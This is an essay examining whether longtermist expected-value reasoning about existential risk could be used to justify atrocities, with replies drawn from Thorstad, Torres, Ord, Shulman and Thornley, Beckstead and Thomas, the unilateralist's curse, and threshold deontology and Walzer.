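In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that such calculations have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. One problem is that they overlook how risk accumulates over time. Bostrom's figure counts the whole billion years as the benefit of preventing extinction now, but humanity would also have to survive every later century. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries. With a billion people born in each, that is 10<sup>11</sup> lives, and the same tiny cut in this century's risk saves about 1,000 lives instead of 100 million. The estimate comes close to Bostrom's only if humanity leaves the time of perils soon and then stays almost perfectly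 safe.

### From a large number to an atrocity

Bostrom was estimating the value of making people safer, not of killing anyone. But if we simply subtract lives taken from lives saved, killing a million people to cut extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point looks like a net gain of 99 million lives.

Häggström wrote in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally. He imagined the head of the CIA telling the president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one in a million chance of killing everyone with it. One millionth of 10<sup>16</sup> lives is 10 billion lives, far more than Germany's population of about 84 million, so a president who trusted the arithmetic might order a nuclear attack on the whole country.

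Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once written a book defending longtermism, made the charge more broadly in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an article for the magazine Current Affairs. It claims that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe." Later that year, in *Against longtermism*, Torres called longtermism quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world.

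In the Current Affairs article, Torres imagines two longtermist philosophers, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in front of two buttons. One would save a million living people. The other would slightly raise the chance that 10<sup>14</sup> future people come to exist. By the philosophers' own estimate, an increase of a millionth of a percentage point would make the buttons equally good, so Torres thinks they would have to flip a coin. Most people would find that repellent, but neither button kills anyone, so the example shows only how longtermists might neglect people in need. To get from neglect to genocide, Torres relies on the psychological claim that people who believe the stakes are so high may use extraordinary means against anyone in their way.

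Torres is sometimes unfair to Bostrom. Torres's article quotes him as making existential risk "priority number one, two, three, and four" but leaves out the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to standard utilitarians. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"*, grants that many of the criticisms of Bostrom are right but thinks newer versions of longtermism, especially Ord's in *The Precipice*, avoid them.

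The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer took up the warning in *The Hinge of History* (Singer, October 2021). He doesn't suggest that any living longtermist would condone an atrocity. But Marx didn't expect a government ruling in his name to terrorize its people either, and Lenin and Stalin still used his vision of history's goal to justify their crimes.

One reader of Singer's column objected that his historical comparison proves too much. Somebody could have warned the young Singer that if people realized how many billions of animals suffer on farms, they might commit genocide to stop it, and he would have been right to ignore the warning. The reader had also never seen a prominent researcher on existential risk publicly recommend violence. Within two years Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes on data centers, though only by governments enforcing a ban. The reader's evidence was therefore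 weaker than it seemed, but the objection still has some force because nearly any cause that people consider very important has the same potential for abuse.

### What longtermists say in reply

One reply is that atrocities rarely achieve what their planners expect. The president in Häggström's example overlooks what a nuclear attack on Germany would do to the rest of the world. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%. That is fifty times his figure for the existential risk from nuclear war, which implies that roughly one such war in fifty would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. If attacking Germany had even a 1% chance of starting such a war, it would add an existential risk of 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times the risk it was meant to remove. The attack fails the survival test, so even a president who accepted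 all of Bostrom's figures should refuse to order it.

The same reply applies to any atrocity that is expected to reduce the risk of extinction only slightly. Killing a million people would affect that risk in many ways, for example by provoking wars or bringing down governments. Each effect could easily be larger than a millionth of a percentage point, and nobody could predict their combined effect. The reply is less convincing when somebody has good evidence that an atrocity would cut the risk by ten percentage points.

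Longtermists also argue that committing mass murder for humanity's sake would undermine the trust needed to prevent extinction. Prevention takes cooperation between governments, scientists and the public, and very few of them would cooperate with the killers. People would also fear that any later warning about extinction would lead to another massacre.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed the problem on a smaller scale. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of defrauding customers. He had been a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Longtermism grew out of that movement. MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, said that it had emphasized honesty and ordinary moral rules for years, and that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify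 the means.

Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) asks how a movement with utilitarian origins could say this. Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* argues that if the evidence showed that breaking the rules would do the most good, effective altruists seem to have no reason to keep them, and Bankman-Fried's real mistake was cheating ineptly.

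Ord offers a partial answer in *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do*, an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He argues against being fanatical about any single goal, and thinks integrity can matter enormously even though people differ far less in integrity than causes differ in importance. For example, if one cause is 1,000 times as important as another, someone who works on it honestly does 1,000 times as much good, but someone whose fraud discredits it may do 1,000 times as much harm. The more important a cause is, therefore, the more reason there is to be scrupulous in pursuing it.

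But someone who follows a rule only because it usually leads to good results will drop it when they feel sure they have found an exception. Accepting the rule for its own sake isn't complete protection either. *Deontology is not the solution*, a forum post, observes that many people who care about moral limits still find ways around them by redescribing what they are doing.

A third reply appeals to rights. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do. As Harris sets out the argument, its key premise covers only cases where some actions have much better effects than all the others, require comparatively little sacrifice from the person acting, and break no serious moral constraint. Nobody can use that premise to defend killing a million people. But the premise doesn't forbid the killing either,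 so a longtermist who wants to rule it out needs a further principle.

### Protecting future people by helping present ones

Singer proposed reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people living now. He suggested that lifting people out of poverty and educating them was as likely to help as almost anything else, and would be worth doing even if our time turned out not to be decisive. Prindle Institute (2022) uses his suggestion to answer the charge that longtermism leads to fanaticism. If Singer is right, the conflict between present and future people mostly disappears. But a reader of his column thought it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty reduces existential risk as well as targeted work such as AI safety research, and Singer gave no evidence that it does.

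Shulman and Thornley make a better case for the same conclusion. They describe a set of precautions against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States $400 billion. They calculate that if these precautions cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by only 0.1 percentage points over a decade, the benefit to Americans would be worth $646 billion. About four-fifths of that would go to Americans already alive, which is more than the cost, so even a government that cared nothing for future generations should fund the precautions.

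Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would also have governments pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund all this. Voters would not accept these policies, so Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit themselves to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics. At the rate they calculate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth about $6.5 million to Americans, and no government would consider killing a million people for that.

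### When the remedy might be the catastrophe

A person who distrusts these numbers might prefer a simple rule against doing anything that could cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Neil Manson examined such a rule in 2002 and called it the catastrophe principle. It requires a remedy whenever an activity could have a catastrophic effect, however unlikely.

Manson compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any earthly cost. The classic objection is that there might instead be a different god who punishes that belief. Similarly, a remedy meant to prevent one catastrophe might cause another. In a passage quoted in *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay, Manson writes that we aren't rationally compelled to adopt a remedy for a catastrophic effect unless we also know that the remedy won't lead to catastrophe.

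The exception the essay considers, for remedies that would themselves cause a catastrophe, doesn't save the principle. If a bare possibility of disaster is enough to rule out an activity, it also rules out every remedy, because we can always imagine some way for a remedy to end in disaster.

Cass Sunstein makes the parallel point about regulation in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002). Taken strictly, the precautionary principle forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between, because every option carries some risk. An agency that keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die without the drug. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

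Two invented stories show how this applies to extinction. A general wants to destroy a city of a million people because, he claims without evidence, a child at school there will grow up to design a virus that kills everyone. His deputy, also without evidence, claims that a child at the same school will grow up to design the vaccine that stops such a virus, so destroying the city would doom humanity.

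Suppose each story has one chance in a billion of being true. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, the general's story is worth an expected 10 million lives, which seems to justify killing a million people. But the deputy's story is worth an expected 10 million lives against the killing. The two cancel out, leaving a million deaths and no expected benefit.

The general could insist that his story is slightly more likely than the deputy's. If the chances were 1.2 in a billion and 1 in a billion, the difference would be worth two million lives, and the calculation would again favor destroying the city. But nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, and a decision to kill a million people would depend entirely on the difference between them.

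To break the tie, the general needs evidence that is more likely if his story is true than if his deputy's is. The city's excellent university doesn't help him, because either child could have studied there. If inspectors found that a laboratory in the city was secretly making a lethal virus and had no vaccine program, that would strongly favor the general's story. He would also know which laboratory to close. Evidence good enough to justify drastic action will often point to a target much smaller than a city.

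A probability can be tiny and still have good evidence behind it. Astronomers base their estimates of asteroid risk on observations and can revise them as new observations come in, as they did for 2024 YR4. The general didn't base his estimate of one in a billion on any observation, so no observation could revise it.

### Whether tiny probabilities should decide anything

Some people would rather stop the argument earlier, by refusing to let very small probabilities decide what to do. The opposite view, which philosophers call "fanaticism," is that however large a guaranteed good is, a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good is better.

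*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows how a series of trades that each seem good can leave a person with almost no chance of benefiting. Imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, which seems a good trade. He keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance that the ticket works by 0.999. After 50,000 trades your ticket promises 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>, so you will almost certainly die that night.

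Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such gambles has one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, you should make all 50,000 trades. Under a timid theory, you may refuse at some point, even if that means turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. A theory that is neither implies that each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first.

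Hayden Wilkinson goes further and defends the reckless option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues that people who reject it must sometimes let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient India. They must also sometimes decline to rank one option above another even though they know they would if they learned more.

Ignoring all risks below some level doesn't work either. Suppose everyone ignores risks of less than one in a million, and a million factory owners each plan to do something that has an independent one in two million chance of killing everyone. They are all free to go ahead, and if they do, the chance that humanity dies is 39%.

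Harris reports that Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that perhaps we should be fanatical on balance, partly because of these problems. They add that the probabilities in their own argument may not be small enough to raise the question of whether to be fanatical.

Even if Wilkinson is right, his conclusion does little to support the general's case. A consistent fanatic has to count the deputy's story too, along with every other remote way that destroying the city might lead to extinction. Fanaticism is also a view about which gamble is better, so someone can accept it and still deny that people may kill to get the better gamble. But rejecting fanaticism doesn't answer an advocate who claims to be removing a 1% risk, since people don't ignore a 1% chance of dying.

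### Ten people who could each act alone

Now suppose that ten governments, rather than one person, could each carry out a drastic act that is in fact harmful, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. With a hundred governments, that chance would be over 99%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

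Requiring several governments to agree before acting makes a great difference. The table shows the results if each government also has a 95% chance of recognizing a beneficial act.

| Governments that must agree | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 40% | Almost 100% |
| Two | 9% | Almost 100% |
| Six | 1 in 360,000 | 99.99% |
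| All ten | 1 in 10 trillion | 60% |

Requiring one partner to agree removes most of the danger, and requiring a majority removes nearly all of it with almost no downside. Giving every government a veto is too restrictive, because at least one would wrongly block a worthwhile act 40% of the time.

These figures assume that the governments make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same faulty intelligence report, they would tend to make the same mistake, and a vote would not protect anyone. A government that wants a second opinion therefore needs one based on different evidence.

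The curse is especially bad when the case for acting rests on a tiny probability. Estimates of a probability around one in a billion can differ by a factor of a thousand, and no one can say which are wrong, so the highest of many estimates may be far too high.

### A certain disaster now against a 1% risk later

Suppose that a government has consulted widely and the evidence is good. It can remove a 1% risk of extinction later this century, but only by causing a disaster that will certainly kill 50 million people now. The disaster carries no risk of extinction, and nothing gentler would work. No real case has looked this favorable. With 8.2 billion people alive, removing the risk saves 82 million lives on average, so the government comes out 32 million lives ahead without counting anyone in the future. If it may not go ahead, the reason has to be a moral limit and not a fault in the arithmetic.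 (The 50 million would not have consented, any more than most people have consented to the risks of building superintelligence.)

Many moral theories treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to get organs for five dying ones, although five deaths are worse than one. By the same reasoning, the government may not kill 50 million people, even though doing nothing leaves everyone with a 1% risk. The answer could be different if the government could afford either to stop a famine that would kill 50 million or to remove the 1% risk, but not both. It would then be letting people die instead of killing them, which would make removing the risk much easier to defend. Torres's buttons pose a choice of this kind.

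Letting people die can be terrible too. In the discussion of Singer's column, one reader called rich countries' failure to intervene in the Rwandan genocide an atrocity, and concluded that a rule against committing atrocities isn't enough. Another answered that people can have a duty to prevent atrocities and a stronger duty not to commit one, even to prevent a greater one. That ranking seems reasonable, but it means the stronger duty would hold even if extinction were certain, which few people could accept.

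Threshold deontology is meant to avoid this result. On this view, people have rights that others may not violate for a somewhat better outcome, but may violate when enough is at stake. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out that moderate deontologists, who hold views of this kind, allow even the most serious constraints to be overridden in such cases.

Suppose the threshold is 100 lives saved for each life taken. To justify killing 50 million people, the government would have to save 5 billion. Preventing certain extinction would meet that test, but averting a 1% risk of extinction would save only 1.64 people in expectation for each one killed. The risk would have to be at least 61%. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, and so is any other, but any threshold above 1.64 would rule out killing 50 million people to avert a 1% risk.

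That protection depends on leaving out future people. If Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> possible lives count toward the threshold, removing a 1% risk of extinction saves an expected 10<sup>14</sup> lives, or two million for each person killed. The government would then be permitted to kill 50 million people to remove an extinction risk of one in two million. Threshold deontology offers almost no protection against the atrocities that Torres fears unless it gives possible people much less weight than actual ones.

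One reason to give potential future lives less weight is that people who never exist, as Finneron-Burns argues, have no complaint against anyone, while the 50 million victims would have a complaint against the government that killed them. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, asks whether longtermists might be right about which future is best and still wrong about what people ought to do. He criticizes an early version of Greaves and MacAskill's argument, in which very high stakes tended to make moral constraints insignificant. Their later condition about serious constraints is more cautious, but a threshold deontologist would say it leaves open how serious a constraint remains when 10<sup>14</sup> lives are weighed against it.

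Other views don't let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a great loss to a few. Here each of the 50 million loses their life, while for each of the billions of other people, the chance of survival rises by one percentage point. If we compare people one at a time, nobody's gain comes close to a victim's loss. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen finds that strong longtermism conflicts with such views, and advises longtermists to argue against them instead of trying to accommodate them. But if extinction did come, each person who died would lose as much as any of the 50 million, so what these views imply depends on whether we compare people's chances beforehand or their fates afterwards.

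In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer sets a stricter condition. He allows a government to override the rights of innocent people only in what he calls a supreme emergency, when the danger is imminent and of an extreme kind, such as conquest by the Nazis, and the government has no other means of defense. He thinks Britain may have met this test when it fought Germany almost alone and had no weapon except bombers too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Britain no longer met the test once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, but most of the German civilians killed by British bombing died after that.

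Extinction is extreme enough, but a 1% risk later in the century is not imminent, so Walzer's test forbids causing the disaster. An advocate might object that the test should depend on when the last chance to act comes rather than when the danger does. If nobody can stop a superintelligence after its launch, waiting until the danger is imminent may mean waiting too long. This is a serious objection to an exact rule about timing. But Russell also believed in 1948 that the last chance to prevent a nuclear war was about to pass, and allowing action on such claims would bring back the general license for preventive war that Luban warned against. Even without the rule about timing, a government would still have to show that the danger was close to certain if nobody acted, and a 1% risk falls far short of that.
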